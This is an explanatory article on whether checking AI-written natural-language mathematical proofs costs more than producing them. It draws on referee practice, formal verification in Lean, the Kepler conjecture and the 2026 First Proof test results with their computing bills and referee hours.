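# The cost of checking natural-language AI proofs compared with producing them

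## What checking an informal proof involves

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement holds in every case it covers. For most of the subject's history, the same specialists wrote and checked proofs. AI systems now do some of the writing. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) reports that language models have begun solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of tokens, the units of text AI companies bill by. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. According to The Indian Express, three were taken down the next day because a sign error in one broke an argument the other two relied on. About 42% of the remaining main results have a version that a computer can check. Someone has to read the prose proofs of the others, and whether reading them still costs less than writing them is an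 open question.

### Informal and formal proofs

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A mathematician would prove it like this:

> Let *m* and *n* be even, say *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. Then *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), so *m* + *n* is even.

This is an informal proof: ordinary mathematical prose that leaves some steps for a trained reader to fill in. With every inference on its own line, the same argument runs:

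1. *m* and *n* are even integers (assumption).
2. There is an integer *a* with *m* = 2*a* (from 1, by the definition of "even").
3. There is an integer *b* with *n* = 2*b* (from 1, by the same definition).
4. *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* (from 2 and 3).
5. 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) (distributive law).
6. *a* + *b* is an integer (the sum of two integers is an integer).
7. *m* + *n* is even (from 4, 5 and 6, by the definition of "even").

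The prose version omits line 6, and readers supply it without noticing. The argument needs that line because every number is twice some number, and the sum is even only because *a* + *b* is a whole number. A formal proof is a list of this kind written in a language such as Lean, in which a program can check every inference.

Now suppose the author uses the same letter for both numbers, writing *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*a*. The sum is then 4*a*, and the author concludes that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of four. A reader can reject this claim by trying 2 + 4 = 6, without finding the faulty line. If the author instead concludes only that the sum is even, the claim is true and no counterexample exists. The proof is still wrong because it covers only the case where *m* and *n* are equal, and someone has to read the line that defines them to catch the error.

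Research papers deliberately leave out far more. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, draws on 95 interviews with journal editors and publishers' staff and on 100 referee reports. He explains that a proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in. Mathematicians therefore write "it is easy to see that" and rely on a shared sense of what is easy, but that sense varies. Greiffenhagen repeats an old remark that a step Bochner called obvious could be worked out in half an hour, while one von Neumann called obvious would take a genius three months. Mathematicians call a missing argument a gap if a specialist cannot routinely fill it in.

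### What a referee does

Before a journal publishes a proof, it asks a referee, an expert who usually works unpaid, to judge whether the proof is correct. Practice varies widely, but it makes sense to check the theorem's statement first. Eric Rowland, a mathematician who has refereed more than 90 papers, has seen many false theorem statements, some in print. In *How to referee a math paper* (Rowland, 2024), he explains that authors misstate the theorem they have in mind, while the proof is fine. These errors are usually simple to fix once someone notices them.

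Rowland advises skipping the proofs at first and reading for the outline, and the editors in Greiffenhagen's study describe much the same habit. The referee then turns to the most difficult step and gives the rest less attention. One editor, given a 70-page paper on a problem he has worked on himself, opens it at page 37 because he knows where the trouble must lie. Another referee read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and believed the second part because it was plausible. *Accepted proofs* (2023) likewise describes how a referee who has met a type of argument before may look only at the details most likely to cause concern.

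Then the referee tries the claim on small or familiar cases. Rowland thinks that making up examples is a better way to find mistakes in a theorem than reading its proof carefully. Experts also compare the claim with what they already know. They become suspicious if the result seems too strong, if the methods seem too weak to prove it, or if the level of detail suddenly drops. Looking for these signs takes minutes, but it cannot establish that a proof is right, as the second version of the even-number slip shows.

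Cited results also need checking. One editor told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student who had checked all his own computations and still reached a false result, because he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Nobody can reread all the literature behind a paper, so a checker can realistically confirm only that each cited theorem exists and is the result the author needs. Some journals refuse papers that rely on unpublished work, which leaves part of this checking to the referees of the cited papers.

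Referees leave line-by-line reading until last, and few do it for a whole paper. They reserve it for the central steps and any that look suspicious. Greiffenhagen's interviewees say that referees rarely find an error that invalidates a result. Much more often, they find a step they cannot follow, write to the author, and wait to see whether he or she can supply the missing argument.

### Three meanings of "verified"

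People who call a proof verified may mean that the argument is valid, that the statement is the intended one, or that mathematicians understand the result. Establishing each of these takes separate work.

From here on, checking a proof means deciding whether it establishes its stated claim. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, imagines a stranger sending her a purported proof in a letter. If it were written in prose, she would have to spend hours on every line before she knew whether to believe it. If it were a formal proof, written in a suitable computer language, a program could check the logic, and she would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

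Someone still has to check that the proof establishes the intended statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worth little. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* says that one of the new jobs in mathematics is making sure an AI system proves what mathematicians want it to prove, and calls this incredibly difficult. A formal proof can also differ from the prose proof it accompanies. The Indian Express reports a preprint arguing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the argument in the paper. If the preprint is right, a program may have accepted the Lean file while the prose argument remains unchecked.

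Checking a proof is different from understanding it. Collas holds that human understanding was always the real product of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are byproducts. Rowland likewise thinks that readers hardly ever care about the details of proofs and mostly want intuition. Digestion, the reworking of a correct proof until people can use its ideas, may take longer than checking did. A fair comparison has to count digestion separately, because including it would overstate the effort of checking.

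### How long checking took before AI

Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing a mathematics paper takes roughly eight to ten hours on average, or one or two working days. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered doing nothing but refereeing a single paper for about six weeks. Refereeing in other disciplines reportedly takes two to six hours. Because the work takes so long, most mathematics editors ask for only one report. The interviewees' figures are recollections, and they come mainly from people who edit highly ranked journals, where papers are probably harder and referees more careful than average.

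The eight to ten hours also cover less than a full check. Rowland admits that he usually cannot certify a paper, because the authors worked on it for months and he can spare a few days or, more realistically, hours. The 2002 essay *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads* argues that many readers presume that referees check the results, but that editors would scare their referees away if they demanded it. Referees also spend less time when they trust the author. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if journals held every paper to the standard they apply to a new PhD. The average is therefore the time spent on a plausibility check, often of a paper by an author with a track record. Another interviewee called refereeing "almost as hard as writing your own paper if you do it well".

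Famous results take more work to check. Two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing him daily, and a question from one of them, Nick Katz, exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the problem.

Publishing a mathematics paper takes much longer than checking it. Mathematics papers take more than a year on average to get from a preprint server to a journal, compared with less than half a year in physics, according to figures that Greiffenhagen cites. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, mention an older comparison of 15 journals with delays between 2.5 and 17.5 months, in which mathematics and engineering were towards the upper end. In their own sample of 2,700 papers from all fields, the time to acceptance varied most between papers in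 the same journal, partly, they suggest, because some authors revise faster than others. If a paper needs ten hours of reading and takes a year to appear, it spends nearly all of that year waiting for someone to work on it. Publication delay is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof is to check, though it does suggest how scarce referees are.

### The Kepler conjecture

The best-known failure of refereeing involved the Kepler conjecture, a 1611 claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". They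 could not certify the proof as a whole, and full publication came nearly eight years after submission.

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that people found the proof hard to check reliably because it consists in part of a great many inequalities with little internal structure, inside a complicated tree of cases. An expert cannot go straight to the hard part of such a proof, because the difficulty is spread throughout. While preparing a reorganised version, Hales's project found an incomplete argument in the published text.

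Frustrated by the delay, Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a formal proof. A large collaboration finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can run the main part of the check in about five hours, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) gives a similar figure. The most demanding other part takes about 5,000 processor-hours. Hales also overhauled the mathematics along the way, so the 20 work-years probably include much rewriting as well as checking.

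The case is extreme, and its computer calculations make it unlike most papers that referees saw at the time. But it shows that a correct and important proof can exhaust twelve willing experts before they can vouch for it.

### Dollars against hours

Producing an AI proof costs money, largely for computing, while checking it takes hours of particular people's time, most of which is unbilled. Comparing the two requires a rate for converting hours into dollars.

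Wages offer one way to compare the cost of checking a proof with the cost of producing it. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey-based estimate of the cost of peer review that is not specific to mathematics, gives a median of four hours and US$179 in wages for a first review, or about $45 an hour. At that rate, an average mathematical report of eight to ten hours costs $360 to $450, a 50-hour report about $2,200, and six weeks of full-time refereeing nearly $11,000. Collas's figure of a few thousand dollars in tokens for a proof falls between the cost of an average report and that of a six-week one. The computing cost is also uncertain. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies like OpenAI spend millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy to produce these proofs. She seems to mean whole programmes of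 work, whereas Collas's figure is for a solved problem.

An average wage probably also undervalues specialists' hours. One of Greiffenhagen's editors said that for some papers, "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details. A company that wants twice as many proofs can buy more computing, but it can't double the number of such readers in a month. Money may get some extra hours from specialists. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, planned to hire anonymous reviewers for its second round with grants and donations from AI companies. A machine that writes a proof unaided uses none of the specialists' time. If that time is the scarce resource and we count only that, even a ten-hour check takes more of it than producing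 the proof did, although at $45 an hour the check costs less than the tokens.

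## Four answers to which side costs more

Whether an AI-written proof costs more to produce or to check depends partly on whether one counts dollars or specialists' hours. People also disagree about how hard proofs are to find, who should read them and what they are for. Some argue that checking will always cost less than producing. Others think checking has become the main expense, and a third group expects computers to take over most of it. Many mathematicians answer that most of the work has always been in understanding a proof and using it, rather than in establishing that it is correct.

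### Checking stays cheaper

A proof is a finite text that a reader can work through from top to bottom, whereas finding one means choosing among a vast number of possible arguments, most of which fail. AI safety researchers often claim that work in general is likewise easier to judge than to do.

The difference is easy to count in formal proofs. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls the rule the mathematician David Hilbert gave for such proofs about a century ago. Each line is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier lines. If *A* and "*A* implies *B*" already appear in the proof, *B* may come next. A program can apply this rule without understanding why the theorem is true.

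If a theorem has a forty-line proof and there are ten legal moves at every line, a program that tries every combination may have to go through 10⁴⁰ candidates before it finds the proof. Checking the proof means inspecting forty lines. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls searching through all possible proofs "usually hopelessly slow".

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a computer can confirm a "yes" that quickly when given the right evidence. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quick. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, which would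 mean that some answers are much easier to confirm than to find, but the question is still open.

The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* symbols?" is in NP, because the proof itself is the evidence. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. In 1956, before anyone had defined P or NP, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could answer the question in time roughly proportional to *n*, or even *n*², it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

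The limit of *n* symbols is essential because, without it, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, and some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Checking a formal proof of bounded length is fast, but if P and NP differ, no method of finding one is fast in every case.

That leaves room for methods that are fast in the cases mathematicians care about. An AI system's training on earlier proofs helps it guess which moves are promising, so it doesn't try all 10⁴⁰ combinations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI also announced on October 26, 2026 that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve one particular problem. If the disproof is right, some searches can run faster than experts thought, but P and NP could still differ, and searching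 could still take far longer than checking.

The analogy also weakens when a proof omits steps, as informal proofs do, because a reader who fills them in has to search for arguments, which is work the author was supposed to do.

Checkers can also stop at the first fatal error, and this advantage does carry over to prose. An author has to get all forty lines of a proof right, but a referee who finds an irreparable mistake in line 12 doesn't have to read the other 28. In OpenAI's October release, one sign error invalidated three manuscripts. But a referee has to read every line of a correct proof, so the average check gets longer as AI systems improve, although more of the effort then goes into proofs worth having.

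A recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how large the difference can be. The conjecture claimed that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. After more than a century of false starts by mathematicians, the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Weinreich (2026), who opposes any use of AI in mathematics in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, grants that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand and that it is much harder to see where it came from. Counterexamples are a favourable case, however, because they give the checker a specific object to calculate with, and a long proof may offer no such shortcut.

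### Checking has become the bottleneck

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, made the best-known case for the opposite view in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He claimed that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for the cost of communication. People can now produce thousands of theories about a scientific problem, and somebody has to find out which ones are any good. Journals built peer review to filter out weak ideas, but AI-generated submissions are already overwhelming the reviewers. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach a consensus within a few years, but they can't do that for a thousand new papers every day.

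Tao was talking about science in general, where it can take a long time to find out whether an idea is right. One of his examples is Copernicus, whose model of the planets was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. Readers don't have to wait for better observations to judge a proof, because everything they need should be in the text or in the works it cites. The claim that checking is the bottleneck for proofs therefore needs its own support.

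In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) predicts that if AI systems become reasonably good at research mathematics, AI-generated proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them. This has already begun to happen on websites that collect open problems, such as the database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. These sites contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for them. In several cases, the people who submitted a proof admitted that they weren't qualified to check it. Human authors are normally the first to check their own proofs, so when the person submitting a proof can't judge it, all the checking falls on others.

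Tao can be right about the bottleneck even if each proof costs less to check than to produce. Suppose that a thousand papers arrive every day, as in his example, and that each takes a referee eight hours. Journals would then need a thousand referees working full-time, whether each paper cost ten dollars or ten thousand to write.

Referees are already scarce. Weinreich notes that editors often struggle to find even one, including for great work, and asks his readers how many of the thousands of AI papers to come they would agree to referee. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, the computer scientist who commented on OpenAI's computing costs, also told The Indian Express that one can't saddle researchers with a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expect them to cross-check it unpaid.

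DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and call OpenAI's release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, as mathematicians read it, criticise it, generalise it and absorb it into their work. This process depends on limited human attention. If companies flood the literature with manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton argue, mathematicians are sure to fall behind in separating the good ones from the noise.

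Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has likewise warned that mathematical institutions are unprepared. His essay uses the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. Its shelves would hold every proof short enough to fit into a book, among countless texts that look like proofs but aren't. Since every book already exists there, all the effort goes into telling the real proofs from the texts that resemble them.

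AI systems are far better than a random shelf, but when attempts are easy to generate and rarely succeed, somebody still has to pick out the one that works. In the March interview, Tao estimated that in systematic studies an AI tool solved a given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, which means fifty to a hundred attempts for each solution. That estimate is dated, since newer systems have done much better on the research problems in First Proof.

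Tao would rather change the institutions than make AI papers fit them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he compares AI to the car. Cars clogged roads built for people and horses, and the new highways brought sprawl and more congestion. In this comparison, journals and conferences are the old roads. The new infrastructure he suggests includes large mathematical challenges in which software verifies the solutions.

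### Machines take over the reading

If specialists' hours limit how many proofs get checked, computers could do the reading instead. An AI system can translate the prose into Lean, where a program checks every inference and people need to read only the statement. Or an AI verifier can read the prose directly and report errors, though it may make mistakes. Lean's check is much more reliable, but it applies to the translation rather than the original text.

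On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published no conventional proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At one line per second, a person would need about 590 eight-hour days just to look at them all. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

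People who accept that verdict have to trust Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that checks inferences, but they don't have to trust Claude. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Tao similarly writes that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

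Until recently, translation took too much work for this to matter much. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Claude followed a simplified version of a proof that mathematicians had already accepted, so it didn't have to deal with an argument that might be wrong. Still, Thomas Hales, who led the Kepler project, now calls automatic formalisation "a practical reality".

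Automatic formalisation has an obvious appeal for journals. In a February presentation, the Topos Institute (2026) listed automatic review of papers for correctness among the things it could make possible. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which algorithms already formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof almost on their own. Weinreich dislikes the idea of machine refereeing but expects AI companies to offer it as the remedy for the flood of papers they have caused. Mathematicians increasingly use AI to scan manuscripts for mistakes, and he thinks it is only a small step from there to leaving all the refereeing to AI. Tao would let AI tools filter submissions but doesn't believe that journals can do without human referees.

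Even with a perfect checker, people must still audit the formal statement. The Topos Institute put this first among the challenges for large-scale formalisation. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people have to read for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people need to audit to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. At six characters a word, the statements are about as long as a 9,000-word article.

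This supports the case for machine checking, since an expert can read 9,000 words in a day. But El Louadi also counts 218 definitions written specially for these statements, in place of standard ones that mathematicians have already vetted. If any of them is wrong, a valid proof could establish something other than the advertised theorem. Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about whether one of the ten formal statements meant what it was supposed to mean. In May, by contrast, five mathematicians published a human-verified version of another OpenAI result on the day it appeared. That result was a counterexample, so the difference may be due as much to the kind of result as to Lean.

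The reported mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof may not affect the truth of the theorem. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the team behind the preprint, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can perhaps ignore the paper, but those who want to learn from it still have to check its argument.

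### Correctness was never the main cost

Tao's essay starts from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps finding that it leaves something out. By the end, he has five stages:

1. Generation: a person or an AI system finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or programs establish that it is correct.
3. Exposition: the authors explain it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
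4. Digestion and acceptance: other mathematicians absorb the result and build on it.
5. Canonicalisation: the result enters the textbooks, stated in its natural generality and with the right proof instead of the first one.

Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest stage, the most valuable, and the one where AI tools can help least. Rewarding generation used to work well enough, because someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students in it and explained it to colleagues. AI systems can produce the solution without the rest. Even if checking took no effort, correct proofs would pile up faster than people could write them up readably, referee them and work them into the theory of the field, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion".

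The Lean check of the Riemann proof, for example, took about a day. Alexander Levi, a columnist at the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* ("Mathematics with AI has sped up") that another Anthropic researcher has since cut the code to 300,000 lines. Mathematicians have also started a project on Tao's blog to turn the proof into a text that people can understand. They want to know why the hypothesis is true, though finding out whether it is true doesn't require this work.

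Like Collas, many mathematicians regard understanding as the real product of their subject. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a similar remark by William Thurston, another Fields Medallist. In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, Goedecke (2026) quotes a declaration in which mathematicians call solving problems only a tool and a proxy for understanding. Almost five thousand, including 25 Fields Medallists, had signed it by mid-September. For the same reason, Tao says authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a program has verified the proof.

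He also wants mathematicians to give less credit for generating proofs and more for digesting them. His use of "digestion" includes refereeing, so some of the work he wants to reward is checking. Weinreich doubts that the offer will attract many people, because checking many AI papers "sounds boring". He also believes that mathematicians understand an argument by writing it themselves, and that reading a machine's proof is a poor substitute.

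Digestion may not remain human work either. After Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, Tao published a digestion of the counterexample on his blog and disclosed that the post reported thoughts an AI system had generated. In the March interview, he was fairly relaxed about incomprehensible machine proofs because people can study each lemma of a Lean proof separately and see which ones are new. He imagined a profession of mathematicians who take such proofs apart and simplify them with AI's help.

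Other writers expect human judgment to become more valuable. The blog post *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026) relates a worry of Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who have used AI to prove new results. They worry that the effort needed to write correct, polished papers is falling faster than the effort needed to judge whether they are important. The Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* says specialists may need to do substantial work to check an opaque proof, and even more to reinterpret it in a way that means something to them.

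In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante supports a similar prediction with an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked readers of the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, they trusted the news less, including that paper, but they visited it more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante infers that people will likewise value experts who can work out what an AI system has done. Newspaper readers are very different from mathematicians, but if he is right, $45 an hour understates the price of a specialist's time even further.

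Tao and his allies make a strong case about what mathematics is for, but some people only need to know whether a statement is true. In the March interview, Tao said that if the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be false, people would quickly abandon cryptography based on prime numbers. Someone deciding whether to keep using such a system can act on a correct proof long before anyone has digested it, so the cost that matters to them is the cost of checking.

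### Where the answers part

Five questions divide the people who give these answers.

1. What should one count? Failed attempts add to the cost of producing a proof. The time people spend understanding it adds to the other side, if it belongs in the comparison at all.
2. How many hours does a check take? The estimates from before AI may be too low, because referees could often rely on an author's track record.
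3. Does quick screening still work? If experts can reject most wrong proofs within minutes, they could cope with far more submissions than they could ever read. Tao suspects that polished AI prose hides the places where a reader ought to slow down.
4. Do gaps turn checking into proving? The argument from P and NP assumes that every step is there to inspect. Checkers who have to supply the hard steps themselves lose much of their advantage over the author.
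5. Can machines do the checking? Lean can check a formal proof, but only after someone has translated the prose, and an expert still has to audit the statement. An AI verifier that reads prose would avoid the translation, provided that people had good reason to trust its verdicts.

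## Generation bills and referee days in the First Proof tests

In the First Proof tests, mathematicians give AI systems problems that people have solved but whose solutions aren't yet published, so the systems can't find the answers online. Rounds took place in February, June and October 2026. For the June round, the organisers published the computing bill for each solution, the experts' verdicts and, for several problems, how long people had taken to find a proof. Their report doesn't state how many hours the experts spent checking, but the schedule of the grading meeting allows a rough estimate.

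### The February trial

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could enter, with any system. The project had no money or formal grading, and mathematicians simply discussed the solutions on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

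The organisers also tried the questions on two public models. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two proofs held up when experts read them. One of those two proofs answered a question from Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda recalls that both models used a published technique without citing it. She suspected this only because their solutions were so alike, and she had to track down the source herself.

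OpenAI entered a model it was still training. After hearing from experts, the company first thought that five of its ten answers were probably correct, and then six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those. OpenAI explains in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. A fair generation cost would include the discarded attempts and the time people spent choosing between them. The organisers of an open contest can't track either. Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that they couldn't even confirm that the systems had worked without human help.

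### Four systems and 39 solutions

For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. They collected problems with human proofs of at most eight pages and had each proof refereed by an expert. They also gave several public models up to 30 minutes on each candidate problem, and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the set was harder for AI systems than a random sample of research questions would be.

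Between May 28 and June 1, four systems each received the ten problems and had 24 hours to return solutions of up to 12 pages, with no further human input. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a single prompt per problem. The other three systems were harnesses, meaning code that calls one or more AI models repeatedly to draft, criticise and revise an answer. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot harness, from UCLA, both relied mainly on the model behind ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The organisers accepted only publicly available models, which excluded Google's specialised Aletheia system and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Technical errors prevented ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade.

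Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The editors hid the systems' identities with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger and gave each solution to two or three referees. The referees were to give most weight to correctness and could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine that a competent mathematician in the field had fixed the error. If nobody would need to review the fix, the revision was minor. A proof that gets a verdict of minor revisions therefore needs no further checking, whereas one that needs major revisions has to be repaired by one person and checked again by another.

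The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, five as essentially flawless and 12 with minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

| System | Bill for the set | Running time | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5.8 hours | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | $1,014 | 7.8 hours | 1 | 0 | 9 |
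| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | $3,186 | 22.9 hours | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | $4,799 | 23.1 hours | 5 | 1 | 4 |

### What the solutions cost to produce

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 a problem, and the harnesses between $36 and $951. These figures cover model use but not the work of writing the harnesses or the cost of training the models. Rented servers added less than $35 across all the runs. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated Momus's bill from its logs and Google's list prices. Momus may be able to do better than it did in its single pass, because the Princeton team found signs that timeouts had corrupted part of the run.

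Because each system had one attempt at each problem, the bills include failed attempts. The most expensive attempt, ProofCouncil's $951 solution to problem 4, failed. It is probably one of the cases that Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician and one of the organisers, had in mind when he complained in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* of systems running up almost $1,000 in charges to get a wrong answer.

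Some of the generation cost reported here paid for checking. In ProofCouncil, a council of other chatbots checks ChatGPT's answers and suggests improvements before any person sees them. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed on one more problem. It might have passed on two more if technical errors hadn't kept it from answering problem 6. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed on the same number. Still, ProofCouncil was the only system to solve problems 3 and 5. Its proof for problem 5 cost $313, took a different route from the human proof, and impressed the referees.

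### How long the referees needed

Thirty people working for two days make 60 referee-days, or about 1.5 for each of the 39 solutions. That is about 12 hours per solution, assuming an eight-hour working day. Two or three referees each reported on every solution, making between 78 and 117 reports in all, which leaves roughly four to six hours for each report.

This estimate is inferred from the schedule. Unless the referees worked long days, it is an upper limit on the time they spent checking proofs at the meeting, because they also took breaks and had to judge each solution's novelty, exposition and citations. But it may not cover all the work. The organisers date the grading from June 4 to 8, so some referees may have continued after the meeting, and the editors spent time turning the reports into verdicts.

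Individual solutions also differed widely from the average. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions were openly incomplete, and another contained two false inequalities on its first page, so referees could presumably dismiss these quickly. But Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician took hours to decipher them. One referee called a solution to problem 6 essentially flawless technically, yet "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Abouzaid counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the exercise's main findings. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

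Four to six hours is less than the eight to ten that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave for an average journal report, but the First Proof referees had an easier job in several ways. The solutions were short. The people who had set the problems suggested referees who knew the field, and the referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. They knew that people could solve the problem, and several of their reports compare the AI solution with the author's own. One referee on problem 2 was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had set it, since he was shocked that a solution cited other people's papers and not his. Referees also had up to four attempts at the same problem to check, so they had to learn its definitions only once.

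None of this helps someone who receives a single AI proof of a new theorem. That reader would probably need more than four to six hours to check it, even if the text were the same length.

*Scientific sinkhole* gives the average referee's wage as $45 an hour, so 12 hours of checking cost about $550. Only eight of the 39 solutions cost more than that to produce. All eight came from ProofCouncil or the UCLA harness, and two of them passed. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each on average, so checking one cost more than 40 times as much as generating it. Even a single report, at $185 to $275, would have cost at least 15 times as much as the solution.

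The actual price of the referees' time may have been different. Abouzaid and colleagues say First Proof gave each referee "modest research funding", but they don't name the sum. Mathematicians have no settled price for this kind of work. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert recalls that she and the other problem writers for the second batch debated whether they should be paid. She writes that mathematicians tend to do such work for only travel and food, although a business would certainly pay for it and the data are very valuable.

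### How long people needed to find the proofs

Before the test, the problem setters described in writing how difficult the problems were. Several said how long they had spent finding a proof, and some estimated how long a graduate student would need. In the table below, the cheapest solution to each problem is ChatGPT's.

| Problem | Time to find the human proof | Bills, lowest to highest | Passed |
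|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | $13–$189 | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, off and on, for the earlier theorem it adapts | $12–$562 | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Not given | $16–$712 | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | $10–$951 | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | $11–$642 | 1 of 4 |
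| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months | $11–$218 | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | $13–$480 | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Not given | $14–$757 | 0 of 4 |
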